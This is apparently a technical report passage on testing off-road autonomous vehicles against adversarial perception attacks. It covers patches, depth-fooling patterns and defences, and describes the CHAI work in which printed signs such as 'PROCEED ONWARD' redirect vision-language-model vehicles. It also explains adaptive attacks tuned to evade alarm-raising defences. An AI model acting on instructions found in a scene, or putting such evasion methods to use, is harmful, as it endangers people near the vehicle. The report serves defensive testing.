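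The effect of scale may be very different on the ground. When a drone holds its height, a patch stays nearly the same size in the camera image, so a patch of the wrong size may never work. When a UGV drives from 50 metres to 5, the patch grows tenfold in the image. If a patch is designed for a distance of 10 metres and works only within 10 per cent of it, the dangerous range is from about 11 metres to 9. At 4 metres per second and ten frames a second, the vehicle crosses this range in half a second, or five frames. The forest vehicle described earlier would then be a metre from its 8-metre decision point, so the patch might fool the vision system for five frames without causing a failure. A patch designed for a slightly shorter distance could be more dangerous.

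The failure of sheets laid on the ground is weak evidence about how an upright sheet beside a track would perform. A drone sees a flat sheet from above, while a low camera sees only a thin strip of it. Grass between the vehicle and the target also matters much more from ground level than from 400 feet.

### The QCar trial

In a smaller experiment, described in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested a ground camera directly by placing patches on a stop sign in front of a Quanser QCar, a small research car. The car's own computer ran the detector, YOLOv5n. The team had trained it on traffic signs pasted into backgrounds from the same camera, and had designed the patches against a larger version of YOLOv5 trained on the same images. The attacker therefore knew a great deal about the target.

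The team tested three "naturalistic" patches, named after a peacock, a dog and a bear, along with plain white and black squares. An image generator had made the naturalistic patches look more like ordinary pictures than noise. At 0.30 metres, the small, medium and large patches covered 6.3, 10.7 and 14.2 per cent of the image. For each arrangement, the car and sign stood still for 15 seconds while the software recorded its confidence in the label "stop".

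The table shows average published results for the two plain squares and for the three adversarial patches. Each value is the change from the clean confidence at that distance, on a scale where confidence runs from 0 to 1.

| Distance | Clean confidence | Small, plain | Small, adversarial | Medium, plain | Medium, adversarial | Large, plain | Large, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | +0.01 | −0.18 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.35 |
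| 0.38 m | 0.71 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The large patches lowered confidence most, but much of that effect came from covering part of the sign. At 0.30 metres, large plain squares produced about 70 per cent of the adversarial patches' effect. The small patches provide better evidence that the pattern itself matters, because at the same distance they lowered confidence by 0.18, while plain squares of the same size barely lowered it. At 0.45 metres and beyond, the adversarial patches had no clear advantage over plain squares of any size.

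Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The clean confidence rose from 0.71 to 0.85 when the distance increased by only 7 centimetres, and the published table has a single clean value for each distance. Repeated clean readings would show how much the confidence varies when the sign is unaltered.

A detector can lose confidence in a sign and still detect it. The lowest average confidence was about 0.40, with the large dog patch at 0.38 metres. A vehicle that accepts detections above 0.25 might still have found the sign in most frames, while one that requires 0.50 might have missed it. D'Urso and colleagues do not state a threshold, and an average doesn't show whether the confidence stayed near 0.40 or jumped between high and low values. They leave braking tests to future work, so the trial doesn't show whether a moving car would have stopped.

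The apparent size of the patches limits how far the result applies to a forest track. In a 640 by 480 pixel image taken with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a square patch would have to be about 1.7 metres wide to fill 14.2 per cent of the picture at 8 metres. An operator watching the video would probably notice it. Smaller patches might work against other detectors, but this experiment gives no reason to expect that at 8 metres.

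### Repeating patterns and false distances

Patches on signs affect recognition. Repeating patterns can instead corrupt a stereo camera's distance measurements, even if the vehicle recognises every object correctly.

With the cameras in the first section's stereo example, a fence 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between the left and right pictures. If its posts are 10 centimetres apart, they appear every 10 pixels. The software may match a post in one picture with the neighbouring post in the other and measure a shift of 40 or 20 pixels. This places the fence at 7.5 or 15 metres, so the vehicle would brake early or late.

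*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, September 2026) describes tests in which Sara Rampazzi's group and two Japanese universities projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then measured part of that vehicle as closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers tested in simulation and with a real vehicle at a controlled site, and found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models.

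The group will present the full study in November 2026 at ACM CCS, a computer security conference. The university's announcement doesn't report distance errors, pattern sizes, light levels or the number of runs. For now, the work is good evidence that a real perception system can make this mistake, but it doesn't show how often a vehicle would make it on a track.

Rampazzi's group also found that a small pattern in the right place can be enough to deceive a stereo system. *DepthVanish* (2025), however, includes an example in which a small patch with a simple repeated pattern left the estimated depth at 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7 metres. The two findings are compatible, because the models and patterns may differ, but a tester should not assume that every striped sheet will deceive every stereo system.

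Evidence from everyday use is stronger for accidental depth errors than for deliberate attacks. Zhao, Nie and colleagues warn in *Mitigation of Repetitive Pattern Effect of Intel® RealSense™ Depth Cameras D400 Series* that fences, wire grids and ventilation louvres can produce "ghost objects" closer than the real surface. These cameras project an infrared texture to make matching easier, but bright sunlight can wash it out, so an outdoor test on a dull day may miss the problem.

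Robot operators have seen the same fault. A user in the support discussion *Wrong depth estimation cased by repetitive patterns* reported that the grilles of a fridge and a door looked much closer than they were, creating false obstacles that could stop the robot. A reply to Lefever in *Inaccurate depth measurements by ventilation grille* lists rows of fence posts and tree-tops among the patterns that can cause depth errors. These reports are informal and give no failure rates, but they agree with the camera maker's explanation.

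A UGV trial should include fences, gates and regular rows of trees among its ordinary obstacles. The tester should count false distances and missing distances separately, because many stereo systems can reject an uncertain match and return no depth. This avoids ghost obstacles, but the vehicle may then fail to stop for a real one.

### Printed words that redirect a vehicle

Some newer robots use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in words. The robot's software then turns the answer into a movement. If the model treats text in the scene as an instruction, an attacker can try to put an instruction on a sign.

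In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for signs with this effect, varying both the words and their appearance. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, but knows the model's task and standing instructions and can send it test images beforehand. Each sign is meant to work in many views of a scene, because the attacker can't know exactly which picture the robot will take.

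A sign's wording alone was often not enough to mislead the system. In one example, the driving system DriveLM correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed", but decided to go when the researchers changed only the sign's colours. In simulation, the attack succeeded 81.8 per cent of the time against DriveLM and 95.5 per cent against CloudTrack, a system that tracks objects from a drone.

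The physical test used printed signs and a small robotic car, and the attack's success rate reached at least 87 per cent. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, the tests covered different lighting and viewing angles. In one case, the model recognised an obstacle and the risk of a collision, but a sign reading "PROCEED ONWARD" led it to conclude that driving on was safe. A test that checked only for missed objects would have missed this failure.

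The 87 per cent figure applies to a vehicle whose decisions pass through a language model. A network that only labels grass and logs does not act on written instructions, so a sign can affect it only as an unfamiliar object or pattern. For a vehicle with a language model, the harmless sheet should contain neutral words in the same colours and size. A second control should carry the command in plain lettering, to show whether the careful design makes the sign more effective. The tester should record the model's written answer and the wheel commands separately, because other software may block a dangerous instruction.

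### Operational red teaming

In the trials above, researchers chose the target, the scene and usually the vehicle's position. An operational red team has to defeat a complete vehicle during a realistic mission. It may not know the route, the camera settings or the time of arrival, and the vehicle's crew can react.

DARPA's SABER programme aims to develop this kind of field testing for military AI, and its plans include exercises with UGVs. Its teams must also gain access, so a pattern that works in a car park would be of little use if nobody could place it near the vehicle's route. No success rates from a SABER exercise against a UGV appear to be public. Useful results would include the number of attacks attempted, the number that reached the vehicle's sensors and the number that changed the mission, along with failures on matching runs without an attack.

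The 2023 TORVICE trial (Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments) came closer to battlefield conditions than the tests with the QCar or at the Florida site. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States ran robotic vehicles in South Australia under electronic, laser and navigation attacks. The trial is a useful precedent for testing whole vehicles against an active opponent. But jamming a signal or dazzling a sensor does not exploit what a camera model has learned, so TORVICE is not evidence of whether adversarial patches work.

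SABER studies a kind of attack on AI that, according to DARPA, had not been practically demonstrated in operational settings. The published trials mostly support DARPA's statement. The desert patches failed, the QCar never moved, and the Florida tests took place at a controlled site. CHAI redirected a real robotic car, but the car was small and the researchers had arranged the scene.

The lack of operational demonstrations is weak evidence about what is possible. Few teams have access to a military UGV, a suitable range and permission to attack the vehicle, and a military that succeeded might keep the result secret. The Florida work also shows that a pattern can affect a full-sized vehicle's perception enough to trigger braking. The lack of demonstrations gives testers reason to doubt large success rates taken from image files, but it does not justify leaving physical patterns out of the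 trial, especially when an ordinary fence can cause the same distance error without an attacker.

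## Choosing a defence and checking that it works

A defence can make the model harder to fool, find and remove the altered part of an image, or raise an alarm and leave the response to the driving software or an operator. Each reduces accuracy, adds computing time or causes false alarms. The table compares the main types.

| Defence | What it protects | Cost in clean accuracy | Onboard computing | How it can fail in clutter |
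|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The model, against attacks like those in training | Usually some, sometimes a lot | None extra | Training scenes lack the clutter on the route |
| Patch detection | Objects with a visible patch on them | Varies by class | Little, if built into the detector | Leaves hide the patch or look like one |
| Patch removal | Objects near a visible patch | May erase real detail | From a fraction of a second to half a minute per image | Busy foliage looks like a patch |
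| Context-consistency check | Object labels | None, if it only raises alarms | A second network | Real objects in odd places cause alarms |
| Masking and voting | Pixel labels, against one patch of limited size | High if it corrects labels, none if it only raises alarms | Many model runs per image | Restored areas omit small obstacles |
| A different type of sensor | Decisions that don't depend on the camera alone | None directly | Extra processing | Grass or dust affects both sensors |

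### Training against the worst perturbation

Adversarial training chooses the network's weights, θ, to make the average of the worst loss within a budget small, instead of the average loss on unaltered images:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's search from the first section. Nobody can solve it exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack such as PGD. For each batch of training images, the software attacks the current model, computes the loss on the attacked images and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. With ten PGD steps, each batch takes about 11 forward and backward passes instead of one. The finished network is no larger, so it runs as fast on the vehicle as before.

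A model trained this way may still fail under a stronger search, as the three-step training in "Testing terrain segmentation with digital attacks" showed. It may also fail under a different kind of change, because the objective covers only changes within the budget.

The linear scorer with 10,000 inputs shows how this can happen. If all its weights have size 0.01, an L-infinity change of 0.01 can shift the score by up to 1.0. Suppose training produces a new scorer with 100 neighbouring weights of size 0.4 and the rest zero. The same change can shift its score by only 0.01 × 100 × 0.4 = 0.4, so the new scorer looks more robust. But a patch can change each input it covers by up to the full range of 1, so a patch over those 100 inputs could shift the old score by 1 and the new one by 40.

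Training a detector against one type of attack can give some protection against others. *PBCAT* (2025) describes patch-based adversarial training that also helped against adversarial textures, which were absent from the training. Under one texture attack, detection accuracy was 29.7 per cent better than with earlier defences. A tester should still run every type of attack in the threat model, including those the supplier did not train on.

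### Ad_YOLO+ and the meaning of "adaptive"

A detector can also learn to recognise patches as a class of object. Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation*, did this with Ad_YOLO+, which extends an earlier detector, Ad_YOLO. Ad_YOLO+ returns boxes labelled "patch" as well as boxes for cars, people and other objects. They trained it on COCO and on drone pictures in which they pasted a patch over the middle of each detected object, covering 30 per cent of its box.

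In a simulator where a robot had to follow a target, average precision for the target was 71.44 per cent with Ad_YOLO+ and 8.76 per cent with YOLOv5s. This comparison overstates the benefit of the defence, because Ad_YOLO+ is based on YOLOv5x, a much larger model than YOLOv5s. Ad_YOLO+ processed 18 frames a second on a desktop graphics card, about as many as YOLOv5x alone.

On clean COCO pictures, Ad_YOLO+ had a slightly higher mAP than YOLOv5x (74.63 against 72.02 per cent), but its average precision was lower for cars (71.44 against 83.33 per cent) and birds (59.22 against 73.61 per cent). Some figures appear twice with different meanings. The 71.44 per cent for cars is also the simulation result, and Gu and colleagues also give 74.63 per cent as a "provable" accuracy under attack. They define provable accuracy as a mathematical guarantee but present no proof, so a tester should treat it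 as an ordinary test score.

They call their attacks adaptive because the patch moved and changed size with the target in each frame. In this reference, an adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. They built their patches against ordinary YOLOv5 models and report none built against Ad_YOLO+. An attacker who had the defended model could search for a patch that lowers the car's score and the "patch" score at once, which is straightforward because the same network produces both.

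Ad_YOLO+ failed to detect patches generated from other sets of pictures, including COCO and ImageNet, so an attacker may be able to evade it by generating a patch from different pictures. The simulation also pasted each patch over the target in full view, so the results don't show how well the defence works when grass covers half of the patch.

### Finding a patch and protecting the object

Other defences locate the patch and blank it out, smooth it or paint over it before the detector processes the image. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 patch defences using 94 patches and 11 detectors. The table gives average precision for people under attacks meant to hide them. The last column gives the lowest score for any combination of patch and detector.

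| Defence | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | – |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| Ad_YOLO | 63.1% | 26.6% |
| Zmask | 56.7% | 6.4% |

The first three defences perform almost equally on average, but NutNet has a much better worst case. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, long enough for the forest supply vehicle to travel 120 metres. NutNet was among the fastest.

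NAPGuard located the patches most accurately, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, best preserved the detection of people. A supplier's figure for how well a defence finds patches is therefore a poor substitute for the detector's accuracy on the objects that matter.

Zheng and colleagues also photographed printed patches at different distances, angles and light levels. The defences did worst when the camera viewed the patch within 30 degrees of head-on, which is roughly how a UGV would see an upright sheet ahead of it. Zheng and colleagues report that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, so the defences would probably score lower against a well-informed attacker than they do in the table.

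Foliage is a particular problem for LGS, which smooths areas where pixel values change sharply. Sunlit leaves also produce sharp changes, and smoothing those areas could remove the only visible edge of a log, even when nobody has attacked the vehicle.

Running a slow defence only when it seems necessary can save time. *ARES* (2025) describes a scheduler that does this and reports up to 8.9 times the frame rate of its baseline. The saving depends on detecting the attack first, and the full delay returns during an attack, when the vehicle can least tolerate it.

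### Objects that don't fit their surroundings

If a detector reports a speed limit sign where the road markings suggest a stop sign, something may have altered the image. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built a check for such mismatches. For each region the detector proposes, the check records a "context profile", which combines the region's appearance with its relationship to other regions and the whole scene. A small network for each class learns to compress and rebuild the profiles of ordinary objects of that class. If the detector labels a region "speed limit sign" but the network for that class rebuilds the region's profile badly, the check raises an alarm.

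Li and colleagues tested six attacks on PASCAL VOC and COCO. Depending on the attack, an attacked region had an 87 to 99 per cent chance of getting a higher alarm score than a clean one. The check caught 54 per cent of 1,000 altered stop signs when the researchers allowed false alarms on 0.1 per cent of clean regions, and 93 per cent when they allowed 10 per cent.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per region may be too high on a vehicle. If the detector proposes 50 regions per frame at ten frames a second, the software checks 500 regions a second and raises a false alarm every two seconds on average.

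Detection of the attacks generally improved as pictures contained more objects, although it dropped or stayed level at first. Li and colleagues suggest this is because a few extra objects make each one smaller without adding much context. The overall improvement is only mildly encouraging for forests, where much of the clutter is leaves and branches rather than separately labelled objects. In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) later built attacks that fooled the detector and evaded such checks.

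A real object can also fail the check, such as a fridge dumped beside the track or an injured person lying in the undergrowth. Yin and colleagues note that unfamiliar data can cause an anomaly just as an attack can. *ContextShift* found that detectors already miss more objects in incompatible settings, so a check that discards suspicious detections would add to the misses.

Suppose a vehicle makes 10,000 detections, of which 10 come from attacks and 100 are real objects in odd places. The check flags 9 of the 10 attacks, half of the misplaced objects and 1 per cent of the rest. This produces about 9 + 50 + 99 = 158 alarms, of which only about 6 per cent are attacks. The software should therefore treat a flagged object as an obstacle with an uncertain label, and slow down until another sensor or an operator has checked it.

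### A guarantee for patches up to a stated size

The defences so far come with test results but no guarantee. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change certain outputs. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, developed one called demasked smoothing, which works with any segmentation model. One version corrects the labels:

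1. Divide the image into columns as wide as the largest patch the guarantee must cover.
2. Make five copies. Each shows every fifth column and hides the rest, so that each column is visible in only one copy.
3. Fill in the hidden columns with a network that restores missing parts of pictures.
4. Run the segmentation model on all five copies and give each pixel the label with the most votes.

A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can change at most two of the five votes. If all five agreed on the clean image, at least three still agree under attack, so the label stays the same wherever the patch is and whatever it shows.

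The other version only raises alarms. Each copy of the image hides one vertical strip, and the strips overlap so that at least one hides the whole patch. The vehicle keeps its ordinary labels but flags any pixel whose label differs in any copy. A patch cannot change a certified pixel's label without causing an alarm.

The table gives results for the BEiT-B segmentation model on ADE20K, a set of varied everyday scenes. The third row gives the share of correctly labelled pixels that the guarantee covers over the whole image, and the fourth row gives that share averaged over classes.

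| | Correcting labels, 0.5% patch | Raising alarms, 1% patch |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU without the defence | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| mIoU with the defence, no attack | 24.9% | 53.1% |
| Pixels correct and certified | 46.2% | 63.6% |
| The same, averaged over classes | 13.0% | 32.6% |
| False alarms on correct pixels | – | 20.0% |

Correcting labels cuts clean mIoU by more than half, and the guarantee covers a far smaller share of the average class than of the average image. Small obstacles fare badly because an object narrower than one column appears in at most two of the five copies, so the other three can outvote them unless the restoration rebuilds the object. In a 640 by 480 image, a square patch covering 0.5 per cent is 39 pixels wide. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person half a metre wide is narrower than that beyond about 13 metres, and could disappear from the output without any attack.

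The patch size also sets a minimum distance for the guarantee. A sheet 0.6 metres wide exceeds the 39-pixel limit once the vehicle is within about 15 metres. At the forest vehicle's 8-metre decision point, the sheet covers 1.8 per cent of the image, so a 0.5 per cent guarantee no longer applies. Developers can choose a larger patch size, but Yatsura and colleagues found that the label-correcting version got steadily worse as they raised the size to 2 per cent.

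The guarantee doesn't cover a second patch, a faint change across the whole image, or pixels on which the votes disagree. It also doesn't ensure that a label is correct. If a ditch is labelled as grass in all five copies, the guarantee applies to that wrong label.

Forests may weaken the method further, because a dense wood often has no visible horizon. Vertical columns worked better than horizontal rows, and Yatsura and colleagues credit this to the clear horizon in most pictures, which lets a column cross most of the background. Speed is another obstacle, since correcting labels in 2,000 images took 1.2 hours on five data-centre graphics processors, or about 11 processor-seconds per image.

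### When a second sensor helps

Lidar, radar and thermal cameras add protection only where they don't fail together with the colour camera. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss 10 per cent of logs. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 1 per cent of logs. But if 5 per cent of logs lie in grass that hides them from both sensors, both miss at least 5 per cent.

A printed pattern does not change a log's shape, so lidar should still measure the log correctly on bare ground. But in tall grass, a wrong camera label can override the lidar's warning. Radar is less sensitive to dust than a camera, but a dry log may return only a weak signal. A thermal camera can pick out a warm person among cool leaves, but it may not detect a log at the same temperature as the ground. If a neural network interprets the thermal image, an attacker can target that network too, as the TNO study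 of infrared video showed.

*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, notes that physical attacks on lidar and radar have also been studied extensively, and that sensor fusion can amplify an error instead of correcting it. A tester should attack the camera while recording the output of every sensor, then separately count the approaches on which every sensor failed and those on which one was right but the fusion software overrode it.

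### The Michigan project on diagnosing attacks

An alarm is of little use if nobody can tell what caused it or what to do next. The Automotive Research Center (ARC) at the University of Michigan began a project on this problem in 2025. The team includes a member from the US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center, one from the company MartinFed and a student from Mississippi State University.

ARC's *Enhancing Fault Tolerance and Resilience in Autonomous Ground Vehicles* has three tasks: describing physical and cyber threats to perception and to the software that depends on it, designing displays that help operators respond quickly, and developing models that detect and diagnose attacks. The team plans to test both the operators and the models in simulation. The project page lists no papers or results, so it provides no evidence yet that any particular defence works. The focus on operators is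 sensible, because an operator can still make a bad decision if a correct alarm arrives among dozens of false ones.

### Shortlisting with AS-ADS

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues propose the Autonomous Systems Adversarial Defense Score (AS-ADS) for comparing defences. They rate each one from 0 to 1 on real-time response (R), adaptability to new attacks (A), interpretability (I) and efficiency (E), then compute

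AS-ADS = 5 × (R + A + I + E) / 4

The four headings make a useful list of questions for a supplier, but the total score is much less useful. It leaves out clean accuracy and false alarms, and a high mark for interpretability can offset a slow response. The ratings also depend on expert judgement. The only defence with a full score of 5 is a patch-removal method by Jing and colleagues, which the review lists as taking 11 milliseconds per image. This appears to be PAD, which took about 30 seconds per image in the patch benchmark. Different hardware is unlikely to explain a more than 2,000-fold difference, so testers should time a defence themselves.

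### An acceptance procedure

The tester should fix the threat model, the failure event and the pass limits before seeing any results, then test the complete vehicle software in this order:

1. **Clean test.** Run the same recordings with and without the defence, and compare results for each class and level of clutter.
2. **Original attack.** Apply the attack built against the undefended model. This checks the supplier's claim but says little about an attacker who knows of the defence.
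3. **Adaptive attack.** Build a new attack against the model and the defence together.
4. **False alarms.** Drive through natural clutter without an attack, and include real objects in unusual places.
5. **Processing delay.** Measure the longest delay from image to command on the vehicle's own computer, with all its other software running and the defence active.
6. **Fallback behaviour.** Trigger the alarm deliberately and record what the vehicle and operator do.

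For a defence that raises alarms, the adaptive attack can maximise

L(f(x + δ), y) − λA(x + δ)

where A is the alarm score and λ sets how much the attack favours staying unnoticed. The tester should try several values of λ. If the defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as cutting out part of the image, the tester can use a smooth approximation of that step during the search and the real defence for scoring. If the defence makes random choices, the search should average the gradient over several runs. For a certified defence, the tester should also try what the guarantee excludes, such as a larger sheet or two sheets.

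Suppose the forest vehicle repeats its 150 approaches with a defence. It fails twice without an attack, 6 times under the original attack and 41 times under the adaptive one. Without the defence, the original attack caused 60 failures, so the supplier could truthfully claim a 90 per cent reduction. Against an attacker who knows the defence, the reduction is only about 32 per cent, and the 41 failures far exceed the vehicle's limit of two.

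The false-alarm test needs a long route. If the vehicle covers 30 kilometres without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1 per kilometre, at 95 per cent confidence, or an average of four false alarms on a 40-kilometre supply run. The stopping distance limits how much delay the defence can add. At 4 metres per second, an extra half second would use up the forest vehicle's 2-metre margin.

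The right fallback depends on the mission. Slowing down and asking an operator is reasonable on a quiet track, but stopping may be the worst response under fire, and an enemy who learns that a striped sheet halts the vehicle can stop it with the sheet alone. The tester should count safe stops separately from crashes and completed runs, and repeat the fallback test with the radio link to the operator switched off.

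## What an accuracy drop says about reliability in use

If an attack lowers a model's accuracy by 30 points, the vehicle's failure rate at obstacles could be anywhere from close to zero to close to 100 per cent. It depends on which errors the attack causes, when they occur during an approach and how the rest of the driving software responds. The IoU drops in the Kaiserslautern study, for example, do not show how often the laboratory's truck would hit something.

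### Which class loses the accuracy

Suppose a terrain model has ten classes, and an attack erases the obstacle class, taking its IoU from 0.70 to zero. The mIoU falls by 0.70/10, or 0.07. Another attack makes the model confuse short grass with tall grass, and the IoU of each falls from 0.80 to 0.30. This lowers mIoU by 0.10. The vehicle can cross both kinds of grass, so confusing them only slows it down through poorly chosen routes, while erasing the obstacles lets the planner choose a route through a log. A tester who ranked the attacks by mIoU would wrongly rate the grass attack as more serious.

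The IoU of the obstacle class does not measure how many obstacles the model misses. Suppose the test images show 100 logs of equal size, and the attack lowers the IoU for logs to 0.50 without adding any false log pixels. The model may have labeled half of each log correctly, in which case the vehicle probably stops for all of them, or it may have labeled 50 logs perfectly and missed the other 50. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to count the logs the model detects as well as the pixels it labels correctly.

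### From frames to encounters

An encounter is one complete approach to one obstacle, however many frames the camera records. Suppose the software raises an alarm if the detector finds the obstacle in at least three of five frames, and only these five frames come early enough for the vehicle to stop. The vehicle misses the encounter if the detector finds the obstacle in two frames or fewer. If the frames are independent and the detection rate per frame is p, the chance of this is

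(1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴ + 10p²(1 − p)³

Suppose a vehicle registers an obstacle only if its detector finds it in at least three of five frames, and the frames are independent. An attack that lowers the per-frame detection probability from 0.9 to 0.4 then raises the chance of missing the obstacle from 0.009 to 0.683, the sum of the probabilities of zero, one and two detections (0.078 + 0.259 + 0.346). If the frames are instead fully correlated, the detector finds the obstacle in all five or in none, so the vehicle misses the same proportion of obstacles as the detector does in single frames.

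| | Encounters missed at 90% detection per frame | Encounters missed at 40% detection per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Independent frames | 0.9% | 68.3% |
| Fully correlated frames | 10% | 60% |

The same 50-point drop therefore multiplies missed encounters by 80 if frames are independent, or by six if they are fully correlated. With independent frames, the three-in-five rule reduces missed encounters when the detector finds the obstacle in more than half of the frames and increases them when it finds the obstacle in fewer. Real frames are partly correlated, so results usually fall between these two cases.

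Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works in the opposite direction, starting from a tolerable rate of missed encounters and deriving a limit on the miss rate for single images. His example is a camera system that warns pilots about no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The system may miss no more than 2 signs in 10,000. It examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six. If misses are independent from one image to the next, the detector could miss the sign in up to 12.4 per cent of images and the system would still meet this requirement. Pai sets the limit at 10 per cent.

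At that limit, the system would miss about 0.5 signs in 10,000. If the detector missed the sign in 20 per cent of images instead, the system would miss 39 in 10,000, almost 80 times as many. A small drop in accuracy per image can therefore use up the whole safety margin.

Pai acknowledges that video images are not independent. He argues that engineers may assume independence when they set the requirement, but not when they check that a finished system meets it. If the images were fully correlated, a detector that met the 10 per cent limit would miss 1,000 signs in 10,000, which is 500 times the target. A supplier's detection rate per frame therefore cannot replace a test that counts encounters. Pai leaves attacks and false detections to future work.

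A repeating pattern of missed detections can be worse than full correlation. If an attack repeatedly hides the obstacle for three frames and then leaves it visible for two, the detection rate is still 40 per cent, but any five consecutive frames contain only two detections, so the alarm never sounds. An attacker who controls the camera could create this pattern deliberately.

### When the attacker chooses the moment

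If an enemy attacks 1 per cent of encounters and the frames are independent, the vehicle misses

0.99 × 0.9% + 0.01 × 68.3% = 1.5%

of all encounters. With fully correlated frames, the figure is 10.5 per cent. An increase from 0.9 to 1.5 per cent may look tolerable, but it is a fair summary of the danger only if the enemy picks encounters at random.

Suppose a vehicle makes 100 supply runs with 20 encounters each. Most of the 2,000 obstacles are bushes and small branches, but 100 of them could wreck the vehicle. With no attacks and independent frames, the vehicle misses about 17 obstacles, of which about one is dangerous. An enemy who can attack 20 encounters will choose dangerous obstacles, and the vehicle will miss about 14 of those 20. The overall miss rate is still only 1.5 per cent, but dangerous misses have risen from about one to about 14. A test report should therefore give the failure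 rate under attack separately from any assumption about how often attacks occur, and count dangerous obstacles separately from harmless ones.

Reliability also depends on when the detector fails during an approach. Wang and colleagues redesigned a stop-sign attack on YOLOv5 to work best between the distance where the detector first finds the sign and the distance where the car must brake. The attack's average success rate across the distances tested rose only from 41.0 to 62.3 per cent, but at 35 miles per hour the car ran the sign in all ten trials, compared with none under the original attack.

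The same detector errors can also have different results on different vehicles, because a car with stronger brakes can start braking later. Wang and colleagues tested a tracker that drops an object after five missed frames. With this tracker, the original attack made a car travelling at 35 miles per hour run the sign in half of the trials when it braked gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, but in none when it braked at 6.0.

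These simulations may understate the danger because they removed detections at random, at the rate measured for each range of distances, which makes misses independent from frame to frame within each range. Suppose a tracker drops an object after six missed frames, and the detector misses 60 per cent of frames. The chance that it misses six particular frames in a row is 4.7 per cent if the misses are independent and 60 per cent if they are fully correlated. A tester should replay the recorded detections in their original order to find out how well a tracker protects a vehicle.

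### Weighting failures by where the vehicle drives

A vehicle's failure rate also depends on its operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations it will meet in use. Suppose a model misclassifies 0.1 per cent of images on open ground, 1 per cent in light scrub and 20 per cent in dense scrub. On a route with 70 per cent open ground, 25 per cent light scrub and 5 per cent dense scrub, its overall error rate is 1.3 per cent. If the proportions are 30, 30 and 40 per cent, the rate rises to 8.3 per cent.

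Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply this weighting to very small groups of similar images, which they call cells. Their reliability model estimates λ, the probability that a classifier gets the next random image wrong:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next image falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier gets an image in that cell wrong. The estimate takes four steps:

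1. Divide the possible images into cells so small that all images in a cell should have the same correct label. The smallest distance between images with different labels in the existing data sets the limit on cell size.
2. Estimate the probability of each cell from how densely the images recorded in use cluster around it.
3. Draw random images from each cell and record the share that the classifier gets wrong. This measures its local robustness.
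4. Multiply the two figures for each cell, add up the products and compute an upper confidence limit.

On one artificial set of points in a square, the classifier's ordinary test error was 1.8 per cent. The average error over all cells was 0.30 per cent, and weighting the cells by the operational profile raised it to 0.49 per cent. The error rose because points near the boundary between the two classes were common in the profile and hard to classify.

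Photographs have far too many possible cells to test, so Dong and colleagues used a neural network to compress each picture into a short list of numbers, eight in their test of an underwater robot. They estimated the operational profile from these lists and tested the classifier on a random sample of cells.

### What the reliability model leaves out

The model predicts the effects of deliberate attacks poorly because its third step uses random draws. In the first section's linear example, a deliberate change always reverses the score of 0.4, but random draws of the same size almost never would, so the model would give that cell an error rate of almost zero. It is therefore better suited to sensor noise and small natural variations than to PGD.

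To include attacks, a tester could replace λᵢ with

(1 − aᵢ)λᵢ + aᵢsᵢ

where aᵢ is the probability of an attack in situation i and sᵢ is the failure rate under that attack. The tester can measure sᵢ, but aᵢ is a guess about the enemy. An enemy who learns that the model is weak in dense scrub will attack there more often, so the tester should try several values.

Dong and colleagues report that their compression kept the main features of the underwater objects but blurred the background, which they considered less important. In a cluttered scene, the background may determine whether a UGV's detector finds the object at all. Dong and colleagues also left out underwater images with more than one label, to simplify the choice of cell size. Doing the same with off-road images would remove many cluttered scenes.

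When a cell contains no labelled images, the method takes the classifier's most common answer as the correct one. If the classifier labels every image in such a cell "grass" when the images show a ditch, the cell counts as error-free. Dong and colleagues recognise this weakness and suggest paying people to label images from regions where the classifier may be very unreliable. They also warn that training data often contain similar numbers of examples from each class, and so may not represent the operational profile.

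### The Jackal robot

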